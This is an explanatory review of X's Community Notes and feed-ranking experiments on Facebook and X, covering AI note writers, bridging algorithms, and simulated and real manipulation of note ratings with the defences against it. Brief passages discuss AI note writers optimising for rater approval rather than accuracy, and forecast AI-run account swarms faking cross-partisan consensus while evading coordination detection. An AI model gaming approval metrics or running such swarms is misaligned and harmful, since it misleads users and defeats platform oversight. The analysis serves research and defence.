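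X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit per day. The limit depends on the writer's score, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, as a share of all its notes. A writer with a score of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

### Are the AI notes better?

R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes reached Helpful status, twice the rate for human notes. But the AI programs write about different posts than people do, mostly ones that users have already flagged, where a note is more likely to succeed whoever writes it.

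Li and Bakker avoided this problem by running their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the human notes, 18% became Helpful, compared with 13% of the AI notes. The 18% is twice the usual rate for human notes, which suggests that much of the AI advantage in R Street Institute's figures comes from the choice of posts.

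Yet individual raters preferred the AI notes. Politically central raters rated them about 10 percentage points higher, and left-leaning and right-leaning raters also preferred them, though the difference was smallest on the right. The AI notes had lower overall scores because they usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

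The most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. In R Street Institute's data, half of the "not helpful" ratings on these notes included the reason "note not needed", often because the software had fact-checked a joke.

These comparisons all measure raters' approval, which the AI note writers are now also designed to get. X trained one version of Grok on what contributors had previously found helpful. The ratings may become a worse guide to quality as AI writers get better at earning high ones, an example of Goodhart's law. Raters will like a note with a neutral tone and two links whether or not the links support its claim, and most volunteers probably don't read every source. Nobody has yet published a large study of how accurate the AI notes are.

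It is also unclear whether AI is adding to human work or replacing it. X says the number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. R Street Institute found that people were writing about as many notes as before, at least until March. However, if the Community Writer still produced 52% of shown notes in September, the number shown per day from everyone else had fallen by about a tenth over the year. Miller and colleagues point out that 42% of posts with a Helpful note have no human note, and conclude that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but people may also have stopped bothering to write notes.

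X has since tried to combine the two. In its Collaborative Notes feature, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

### Why ranking a feed is harder

Community Notes shows that a bridging algorithm can run for years on a large platform and pick out notes that both sides accept. The same formula may not work as well for ranking posts, because a feed lacks many of the conditions it depends on.

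Ranking a feed involves far more items than Community Notes does. From September 2025 to March 2026, about 200 notes a day reached Helpful status across all of X. Social Media Today reported that Twitter's feed selected and ranked about 1,500 posts per user session in 2023. Volunteers can't rate that many posts, so a platform would have to use likes and viewing time instead.

Likes are much harder to interpret than ratings. Contributors all answer the same question about a note, while people like a post because it is funny, because they agree with it or because a friend wrote it. Viewing time is even harder to interpret, since people also stop to look at things that infuriate them.

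Feeds also have very little that corresponds to a "not helpful" rating. The split note stayed hidden because left-leaning raters rated it not helpful. In a feed, most of them would scroll past, and the data would look like the one-sided note's, where only the penalties kept the intercept below 0.40. The penalties would not have been enough if the right-leaning raters had been at +0.3 instead of +0.5. The same calculation would then give an intercept of 0.55, and the note would pass without a single rating from the left. A platform could treat every view without a like as a zero, but people also scroll past most of the posts they don't object to.

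Community Notes can also wait for clear ratings. Each note gets one public verdict that applies to everyone, and X doesn't show the note if its ratings are unclear. Nearly nine in ten notes stay undecided, and most users never notice. A feed, however, has to put something at the top for each person every time they open it. Leaving a post unranked until there was enough evidence would effectively hide it during the hours when most people would have seen it.

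Community Notes and bridging-based ranking also have different goals. A note succeeds if it is accurate and stops people from spreading something false, so the research on notes measures reposts, deletions and ratings. It does not measure trust between opposed groups, which bridging-based ranking is meant to build.

The formula would probably transfer best to the comments under a single post, because they all respond to the same thing and some platforms already let people downvote them.

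## Faking agreement in Community Notes, and the defences

Anyone who wants to sway an online vote can open more accounts. Community Notes partly defends against this because its model attributes one-sided support to the raters' viewpoint. The split note in the earlier example scores 0.3 however many people on the right call it helpful, so adding many identical accounts has almost no effect.

Very small groups face another barrier. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on a note's score works like about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing. A note that everyone on both sides rates helpful would score 0.8 if the model fitted the ratings exactly. With the penalty, it scores only 0.29 after five ratings (0.8 × 5/14) and 0.42 after ten (0.8 × 10/19), just enough to pass the threshold of 0.40.

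X doesn't know anyone's politics, so the Community Notes model infers viewpoints from past ratings. This is a weakness because people can give ratings that don't reflect what they think. One operator could run accounts that seem to disagree with each other and have them all support the same note, creating synthetic consensus, or faked agreement across viewpoints.

### How many notes could someone push up?

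Selvam and colleagues tested this in simulations on X's real rating data, without changing any live notes. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X. They first confirmed that simulated accounts could end up spread across most of the viewpoint scale. Then, for every note less than two weeks old, they estimated the fewest extra ratings that would lift it over the threshold. They left out older notes because their status is locked.

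The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten ratings could push over the threshold. The first column of results uses only viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached, and the second uses the full range among real contributors.

| Notes scoring below | Viewpoints reached in simulation | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the Not Helpful cut-off) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
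| 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure is 10.7%, but 7.0% seems better supported because it relies only on what the simulated accounts achieved. With either figure, the risk is concentrated among notes that nearly passed. The researchers describe the bottom half of notes as "lower quality", but this refers to the notes' scores, and some of them are probably accurate notes that few people had rated.

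Selvam and colleagues show that a "not helpful" rating can, in unusual cases, raise a note's score, which they call "arguably an undesirable property". This can happen because the model fits a line through the ratings, and one outlying rating can tilt the line.

Pushing up one note costs an estimated $30.50. This covers phone plans for ten accounts, at $3 a month each, and the labour for ten ratings, at 5 cents each. The estimate leaves out the work of giving each account a rating history, but an operator could spread the cost by using the same accounts on many notes.

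These figures come from a simulation of the core model alone, without the other safeguards that X runs on top of it, so they do not show the share of notes that someone could push up on X today. The simulation also assumes that nobody else reacts. In practice, a note attracts many more ratings once it becomes public, and a bad one may soon disappear again.

### Voting notes down

Taking a note down seems to be easier than getting one published. In Laprevotte's simulation of the core model, a single account with an established history could remove 24.4% of published notes, and five could remove 66.4%. Five accounts could get only 4.0% of pending notes published.

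The likely reason is that many published notes barely passed. Half of the notes that X publishes score below 0.416 in Laprevotte's version of the model, so a small loss of support is enough to drop them below the threshold for publication. His version matches X's decisions only moderately well and omits several safeguards. The real shares are probably lower, but there is no obvious reason for the imbalance to go away.

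In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked how many dishonest contributors it would take to break the whole system. They ran X's published algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Because the notes were simulated, they knew which ones were truly helpful.

In one version, the bad raters voted down any note they thought was helpful. When they made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. X has a filter that drops contributors whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. It worked when there were few bad raters, but past about 12% they had enough influence to change the verdicts, so their ratings matched and the filter no longer dropped them.

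In another version, the bad raters voted down only helpful notes that leaned to one side. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they could suppress every such note, while the other side's notes appeared as usual. In less favourable conditions, for example when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

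The simulated raters follow simple rules, and real ones may be harder or easier to overwhelm. About 605,000 people write or rate notes each month, so a 5% share would be about 30,000 accounts and a 20% share about 120,000, which is a lot to run unnoticed.

A group needs far fewer accounts if it targets only a few posts. Indicator reports that five accounts worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. They also posted their own notes saying no note was needed, sometimes with identical wording. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

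Indicator suggests that this was the first documented case of an organised political effort to game Community Notes. It doesn't know who was behind the accounts. Some of their objections to the notes were correct, and some of the notes survived.

It is hard to say how many notes the five accounts removed. Indicator found that more notes than usual disappeared from these tweets. But about three in ten displayed notes disappear anyway, as Chuai and colleagues found, and political notes disappear more often. Ordinary Conservative supporters may also have voted against the same notes without any coordination.

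Indicator links its finding to the simulation by Truong and colleagues, but five accounts are far fewer than 5% of X's contributors. They matter because they all rate the same notes. The median note that X publishes has 57 ratings, according to Laprevotte, so five more would make up about 8% of the total. That could easily be enough to affect the outcome for a note that barely passed.

### What the defences cost

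The most promising defence stops manipulators from choosing which notes they rate. X sometimes picks contributors and asks them to rate a note they didn't seek out. It now calculates a second score from these solicited ratings alone, and if the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. Selvam and colleagues developed this check, and X adopted it before they published their results.

If X solicited ratings from 1% of contributors, an operator would need an average of 100 accounts to get one into the sample. Ten ratings would then take 1,000 accounts, and the phone plans would cost $3,000 instead of $30. A government or a national campaign could still afford that, but 1,000 accounts are much harder to hide than ten. The check also doesn't slow down honest contributors, who can still rate whatever they like.

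One limit is that many notes have few solicited ratings. Laprevotte compared his own proposal for publishing more notes with a loosened version of one of X's scoring models. Of the notes that only his proposal would add, 5.5% had the three solicited ratings he needed to grade them, compared with 28.8% of those that only the loosened model would add. X had not published any of these notes, and the notes it does publish may have more solicited ratings. Still, a second score based on two or three people's ratings can't reliably detect faked agreement.

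As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check can stop a note from appearing but doesn't bring back a note that a group has voted down.

X's other defences have costs of their own:

- X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in the same way, and can drop their ratings or recalculate scores without them. The UK accounts, with their copied text, look like an easy case. But volunteers who all follow the same politician will also rate many of the same notes, and X may discard honest ratings along with the fake ones.
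- X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that does badly on this test has to gather more ratings, which delays it.
- A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. This stops one-sided groups but does little against accounts that already pass for both sides.
- Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive, but they would also turn away honest people who lack a suitable phone number.
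- A higher threshold would take more fake ratings to reach, and fewer good notes would reach it too.

Another idea is to give each contributor several viewpoint scores instead of one, which would make diversity more complicated to fake. Selvam and colleagues warn that the model might then bridge differences that don't matter, such as writing style or a taste for jokes.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to contributors whose ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, tend to match the quality scores calculated from everyone's ratings. They tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, adding simulated groups that tried to suppress notes from the other side. The scores of the targeted notes moved 8% to 39% less than under X's model, measured by squared distance, so the change weakened the attacks but did not stop them. An operator could also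 gain a high weight by rating honestly for a while, and the attackers in this test were accounts with established records.

Unlike most defences, their method also makes the system faster. On notes with many ratings, it matched the accuracy of X's model with 26% to 40% fewer ratings.

### Speed and openness against security

Laprevotte's own proposal shows how hard it is to publish notes faster without a trade-off. His rule publishes a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X published earlier, counting support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. The note must also withstand one more strong opposing rating. If X added this rule to its current system, it would publish 39% more notes. The table compares the core model with two versions of the rule. The second version requires a note to pass even if one of its supporting ratings is removed.

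| | Core model | With the faster rule | With the stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published notes that one account could remove | 24.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Waiting notes that five accounts could push up | 4.0% | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| Median time gained on notes both would publish | – | 53 minutes | 10 minutes |

Under the faster rule, a note needs approval from only one of the two systems, which makes notes much harder to remove but over four times as easy to push up. The stricter version restores some protection against pushing notes up but gives up most of the gain in speed. Which is better depends on whether X is more worried about losing good notes or showing bad ones. Given the UK case, losing good notes seems at least as urgent.

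Publishing the code and ratings, as X does, involves a similar trade-off. Manipulators can study the model with little effort, but the same data let Indicator analyse the UK accounts and let Laprevotte and Selvam's group test defences. Hiding the data would hinder both manipulators and the people looking for them, and manipulators could still learn something from which notes appear.

Meta has been less open than X about its notes. According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), Meta told the board that it had detected no coordinated gaming of its notes. The board couldn't check this because Meta gave it only summary figures, in confidence. Meta says it plans to publish data similar to X's.

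Meta requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and it admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list. A group that applies together will therefore probably not get in together, but neither will honest volunteers in a country where the programme has just started and needs raters.

The board was not convinced these measures were enough. It recommended that Meta at first leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and that it not introduce notes during crises or long conflicts. In its response, *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta agreed to keep the board informed about any criteria it considers but did not commit to a list of countries.

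### What a bridging feed would face

Manipulators would have much more to gain from a feed that ranked posts by diverse approval than from Community Notes. A note adds a few sentences to one post, while a place at the top of millions of feeds can bring customers, donations or votes. Someone who wouldn't spend $3,000 to publish a note might spend it to get a post to the top of those feeds.

A feed would also have more signals to fake. Community Notes uses one kind of rating, from accounts that have passed checks on their age and phone number. A feed uses likes, replies, follows and viewing time, usually from any account, and an account can acquire an apparent viewpoint just by using the app.

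Popular posts would be harder to manipulate because they have more votes. In the earlier example, where 200 Red users had voted, 40 fake Red accounts were enough to lift post P above post Q. If 20,000 Red users had voted, it would take 4,000. New posts are easier to manipulate because they have few reactions, and their early ranking affects whether they get more.

Solicited ratings would be harder to use in a feed. At the rate Kuaishou reported for its questionnaires, a post with a million views would collect fewer than 100 answers, and one with 10,000 views would collect less than one on average. A platform could still pause a post's spread if the people it asked disagreed sharply with the people who had chosen to react. This would work only for posts that had already reached a large audience, but those posts matter most.

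Outsiders would be less able to spot manipulation. A platform can publish contributors' ratings of notes under pseudonyms, but few users would want it to publish everything they had liked or watched. The platform would have to police itself, and it may not be eager to. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures on which revenue depends.

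Their main concern is groups of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to how people respond. They warn that such groups could create a consensus that appears to cross political divides, partly by liking posts. This warning is a forecast and isn't based on a measured case. The Oversight Board also warned in 2026 that AI agents make it easier to create and run accounts at scale, but it cited no example of them gaming a notes system.

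AI would not make the attack on Community Notes much cheaper, since $30 of the estimated $30.50 goes on phone plans, but it could make the accounts harder to detect. Software that detects coordination looks for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and AI can give each account its own style, interests and daily rhythm. Platforms that tighten detection in response will also catch more genuine campaigns, in which many real people suddenly say the same thing.

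Past campaigns have often reached few people. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and the researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. A bridging feed might give such campaigns a wider audience if their accounts could pass as users from both sides.

Even so, manipulators can probably promote a post more easily in an engagement-ranked feed than in a bridging system, because they don't need accounts that pass for opposing groups. But a bridging system is more exposed to suppression, because it gives each side something close to a veto. This is how a handful of accounts could threaten notes in the UK. A feed without a "not helpful" button would be less exposed to this, but it would also have less information about what the other side objects to.

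## Experiments that switched off or reordered the feeds of Facebook and X

Building and defending a bridging feed makes sense only if a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents (affective polarization). Researchers have tested this by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users and surveying them afterwards. Three large trials on Facebook found no effect on affective polarization. One experiment on X found that the platform's algorithm changed users' political opinions but not their affective polarization, while another shifted affective polarization within a week. The researchers changed very different things about the feeds, which probably explains much of the disagreement in their results.

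### Three trials with Meta in 2020

In autumn 2020, Meta let a team of academics alter the feeds of consenting American users for three months around the presidential election. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and could not censor the findings. Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

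Each trial tested a popular remedy. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a chronological feed to some of the 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users they studied. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the same group removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tried to weaken echo chambers. For some of their 23,377 participants, they demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and pages that shared the participant's political leaning. They used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

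| Share of the Facebook feed | Usual ranking | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| From opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |

On Facebook, the chronological feed nearly halved the share of uncivil posts but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Removing reshares reduced the political news participants saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, but also left them knowing less about current events. Princeton SPIA quotes lead author Andrew Guess as explaining that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

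People given a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. Removing reshares led to a smaller drop. Iyer reports that the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user and the group without reshares 64% more, which implies a fall of about 5%. If ad views fell in proportion, Meta would lose about $3 billion a quarter at its 2026 revenue. Demoting like-minded sources had no significant effect on time spent. Participants became more likely to react to each like-minded post they still saw, so the demotion did not reduce their interest in such posts.

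None of the three trials detected a change in affective polarization. Cunningham (2023) analyzed the results and put all the estimated effects below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. If the thermometer gap has a standard deviation of 30 degrees, as in the earlier example, 0.03 standard deviations is 0.9 degrees, or a year and a half's rise in polarization. The trials could have missed a shift of about a degree, but probably not one of three or four degrees. Nyhan and colleagues also found no measurable effect on seven other political attitudes, such as ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

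After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its ordinary feed, which served as the comparison, to limit false claims of voter fraud. One change was the extra weight for reputable news publishers that some employees wanted to keep. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess's group did not account for these emergency measures when it reported on the chronological feed. Readers may therefore have concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm shows people less political misinformation than a chronological feed does, when the trial partly compared the chronological feed with a temporarily modified version of that algorithm.

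### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

Most people in the Meta trials had used Facebook's algorithm for years, so taking it away for three months can't show what it did to them when they first encountered it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by including people who had been avoiding X's algorithm.

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". That summer, researchers working without X's cooperation randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment moved some people onto the algorithmic feed, moved others off it, and left the rest where they were as comparison groups. In all, 4,965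 people completed the study.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
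| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant except the last. None of the effects of switching off were.

These effects are small by Cohen's rule of thumb, though some look larger in percentage points. People who switched the algorithm on became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, positively. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

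About 3,760 participants started on the algorithmic feed, three times as many as started on the chronological one. The estimates for switching the algorithm off are therefore more precise than those for switching it on, so a shortage of participants does not explain why switching it off had no effect.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it started following more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm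 off still sees posts from the accounts they followed because of it.

This explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are limited. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only about 560 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and feed recordings for fewer. These people had also chosen to avoid the algorithm. They were slightly older and better educated than the others and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't measure, such as how much they like control.

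If the explanation is right, many of the old ranking's effects would persist under a reformed one. Even if X replaced its value model, its users would still follow the activists whom the previous model recommended. X's August 2026 formula also lowers the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow, which would give those earlier follows more influence over what the user sees.

The null result on affective polarization is harder to reconcile with earlier findings. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, tweets from Twitter's algorithmic feed made readers feel worse about their political opponents than tweets from the chronological feed did. But those readers reported their feelings right after reading each tweet, while Gauthier's participants answered a general survey after seven weeks. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties may be too rigid to change in so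 short a time.

### Moving hostile posts with a browser extension

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, kept X's algorithm and moved only one kind of post. They used a browser extension, an add-on program that can alter a web page before the user sees it, as an ad blocker does. Such an extension can work without the platform's consent or knowledge. The team has released its code so that others can test their own rankings, according to the University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026).

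The experiment took place during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. An earlier version of the article, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail:

1. When a participant opens X's "For you" feed on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts and sends them to the researchers' server. This adds about three seconds, for the control groups as well.
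2. Software picks out the political posts, including posts about news and social issues.
3. A large language model checks each political post for eight attitudes: animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, social distrust, a wish to keep one's distance from the other side, and biased judgement of political facts. A post that expresses at least four of them counts as hostile.
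4. In one experiment, the server moves all hostile posts far down the feed, where the participant will find them only after a lot of scrolling. In the other, it takes hostile posts from other participants' feeds and inserts them, about one for every 30 posts, choosing posts that fit the participant's own politics.
5. The extension displays the new order. Now and then it adds a short survey that resembles a post, asking how the participant feels at that moment.

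The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days to give the researchers a baseline. It then reordered them for seven days, and participants filled in a final survey the day after. Each experiment had its own control group. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their use of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

| Effect on a scale from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
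|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Calm and excitement did not change, and the effects on emotions were no longer significant in the final survey.

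Piccardi and colleagues equate the 2.1 degrees with about three years of rising polarization. The margin of error runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost zero or nearly twice the estimate. The two experiments produced shifts of similar size in opposite directions, which would be unlikely if neither effect were real. But a change of that size in a survey answer doesn't mean that three years of polarization were undone. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

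The 2024 version of the article reported no significant effects on engagement. According to ScienceBlog, however, the published results show that people with fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted at a slightly higher rate to the posts they did see. In another extension experiment, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People again spent less time on the platforms, and they saw fewer ads. A platform that demoted hostile posts would probably lose some revenue, at least at first.

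A platform should also expect writers to adapt. Under the rule of four attitudes, a post stays where it is if the model detects only three, so a campaign could test different wordings until its attacks fell below the threshold. Fake accounts would be less of a problem than with diverse approval, because the score depends on the text and not on who likes it. But someone has to define hostility. Both parties accuse each other daily of "biased judgement of political facts", and a platform that let software decide such cases would have to defend every decision.

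The participants were not typical of X's users either. They used X on computers, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds had to be about politics or social issues, which excluded about a quarter of the people screened. The effect would presumably be smaller for people who see fewer such posts.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the two experiments seems to be how much hostility they removed. In the trial by Nyhan and colleagues, the average participant saw about 8 uncivil posts a day under Facebook's usual ranking, and demoting like-minded sources removed just over one of them. In the experiment on X, the average participant saw 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Demoting the hostile posts cut exposure to them by 91%, or roughly 15 posts a day. The two studies define hostility differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is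 very large.

The posts that replaced the removed ones also matter. When Nyhan's group demoted like-minded sources, much of the space went to sources that leaned neither way, and less went to opposing sources. Facebook's chronological feed removed more incivility but brought in more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which may have offset the benefit. On X, the browser extension moved hostile posts down and the next posts in the feed moved up, so the experiment came much closer to testing the effect of hostility alone. Switching off X's algorithm replaced much of the feed, but people still saw attacks from accounts they followed.

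The length of the experiments can't explain the pattern in any simple way, because the shortest one found the effect. The Meta trials surveyed people six to thirteen weeks into the changes. A calmer feed may make a difference at first until people get used to it, in which case a survey after one week would detect an effect that a survey after three months would miss.

The platforms also differ in how much politics their users see. Civic posts made up about 7% of the median American user's Facebook feed in 2020, while political and social posts made up 32% of what Piccardi's participants saw on X. Changing how a feed ranks politics can't have much effect on people who see little of it. In a commentary that Beckwith quotes, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings about one platform may not hold for another, or for the same platform four years later.

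Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. With a standard deviation of 30 degrees, a shift of 2.1 degrees is 0.07 standard deviations, which is larger than the Facebook trials' estimates allow, even with their margins of error. But the low end of Piccardi's range would be well within those margins.

### When everyone's feed changes

Even the largest of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users, while everyone else's stayed the same. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare this to testing whether high demand causes blackouts by overloading a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, there is no blackout, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that demand is harmless. If the experimenter overloads enough substations to bring down the grid,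 the control group loses power too, so there is still no difference between the groups.

Social media users affect each other. A person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. If less hostile feeds make people less hostile, their friends in the control group may benefit too, which would make the measured difference smaller than the real effect.

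Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that removing a cause doesn't necessarily reverse its effect. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would forget hardly any of their Spanish, but that wouldn't show the app had taught them nothing. The results of Gauthier and colleagues seem to be a real example.

These experiments, like Facebook's own tests before its 2018 overhaul, can hardly detect a change in what people write. Only a few hundred of Piccardi's participants saw fewer hostile posts, so no politician on X could have noticed a loss of reach. If writers respond to rewards as much as parties and publishers claimed after 2018, the experiments miss the most important effect of a new ranking.

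Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the team behind a larger, six-month extension experiment, argues that a platform would get bigger effects than researchers do because it can change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and also changes the feeds of users' friends and the incentives of writers. Using similar reasoning, Cunningham makes a rough estimate for the Meta trials that social media's overall influence on polarization is 10 to 20 times what such experiments would measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about the largest the trials could miss, would then become 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a total rise in polarization of 1.1 in the United States between 1978 and 2020.

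By that calculation, the null results rule out little, but this isn't evidence that the effect is large. Cunningham himself doubts that social media accounts for most of the rise in polarization, because polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Wider adoption could also weaken an effect, because writers would have a reason to find wordings that the software misses, and users who enjoy a fight might leave for another network.

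Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend longer studies, simulations and experiments that change the feeds of whole clusters of connected people. Cluster experiments would capture how friends affect each other, though in practice only a platform could run one on a large scale. Even in a large trial, a national politician would have followers in every cluster and would keep writing for the majority whose feeds had stayed the same. To change that politician's incentives, a platform would have to change the ranking for the whole country, and researchers could then compare the country only with other countries or with itself in earlier years.

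## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: five alternative rankings on three platforms

Outside researchers can run a trial for longer than a week and compare several new rankings at once, though they can't change a whole country's feeds. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to alter what American volunteers saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, a network of discussion forums. They tested five new rankings against the platforms' usual ones.

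On average, the new rankings slightly reduced affective polarization, and the researchers concluded that platforms could get this benefit without necessarily losing engagement. The reduction is believable but so small that the experiment could barely detect it. The conclusion about engagement fits X much better than Facebook.

### An open competition

In January 2024, Stray and colleagues invited anyone with an idea for a better ranking to submit a working prototype, and offered $60,000 in prizes. A panel of academics looked for a plausible theory of how each ranking would change people's attitudes or knowledge, and for an effect large enough to detect. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *notes from todays info session*, the organisers told entrants to make as big a change as possible without driving users away.

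The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge picked eight finalists from 21 entries. One was designed to demote links to news sites with low credibility, and another to warn people against scrolling further once the good posts had run out. The organisers could recruit enough participants to test only three winners, plus two rankings they chose themselves. Those two used software from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that also helped pay for testing them.

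The extension worked much like the one in Piccardi's experiment, and again delayed the control group's feeds as well. It usually reordered the first 50 posts the platform had chosen and, for some rankings, removed or added posts. Advertisements and posts without text stayed in place.

The organisers screened more than 250,000 people to find enough who used Chrome and did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and counted as participants. Each ranking had about 1,400 participants, and the control group had about twice as many. About 62% of all participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

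### How each ranking chose posts

Two of the rankings relied on Perspective, a free Jigsaw service that scores text from 0 to 1 for qualities such as "insult" or "threat". In 2024 Jigsaw added experimental scores for qualities that might help bridge divides.

The ranking called Uprank Bridging sorted posts and comments by the average of six of these scores: reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, personal story and affinity (a reference to shared interests or outlooks). A second version, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for hostile writing:

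score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, which means treating someone as inferior or as an outsider. "Toxicity" covers insults, threats, attacks on someone's identity and general rudeness. Two invented posts show how much the subtraction matters:

| | Bridging | Persuasion | Toxicity | Score, Uprank Bridging | Score, with toxic posts demoted |
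|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant's furious story about a landlord | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.5** | 0.0 |
| A polite question about bus times | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.1** |

The first ranking puts the tenant's post at the top because it tells a personal story and argues a case, but the post's anger cancels out the benefit of both in the second ranking.

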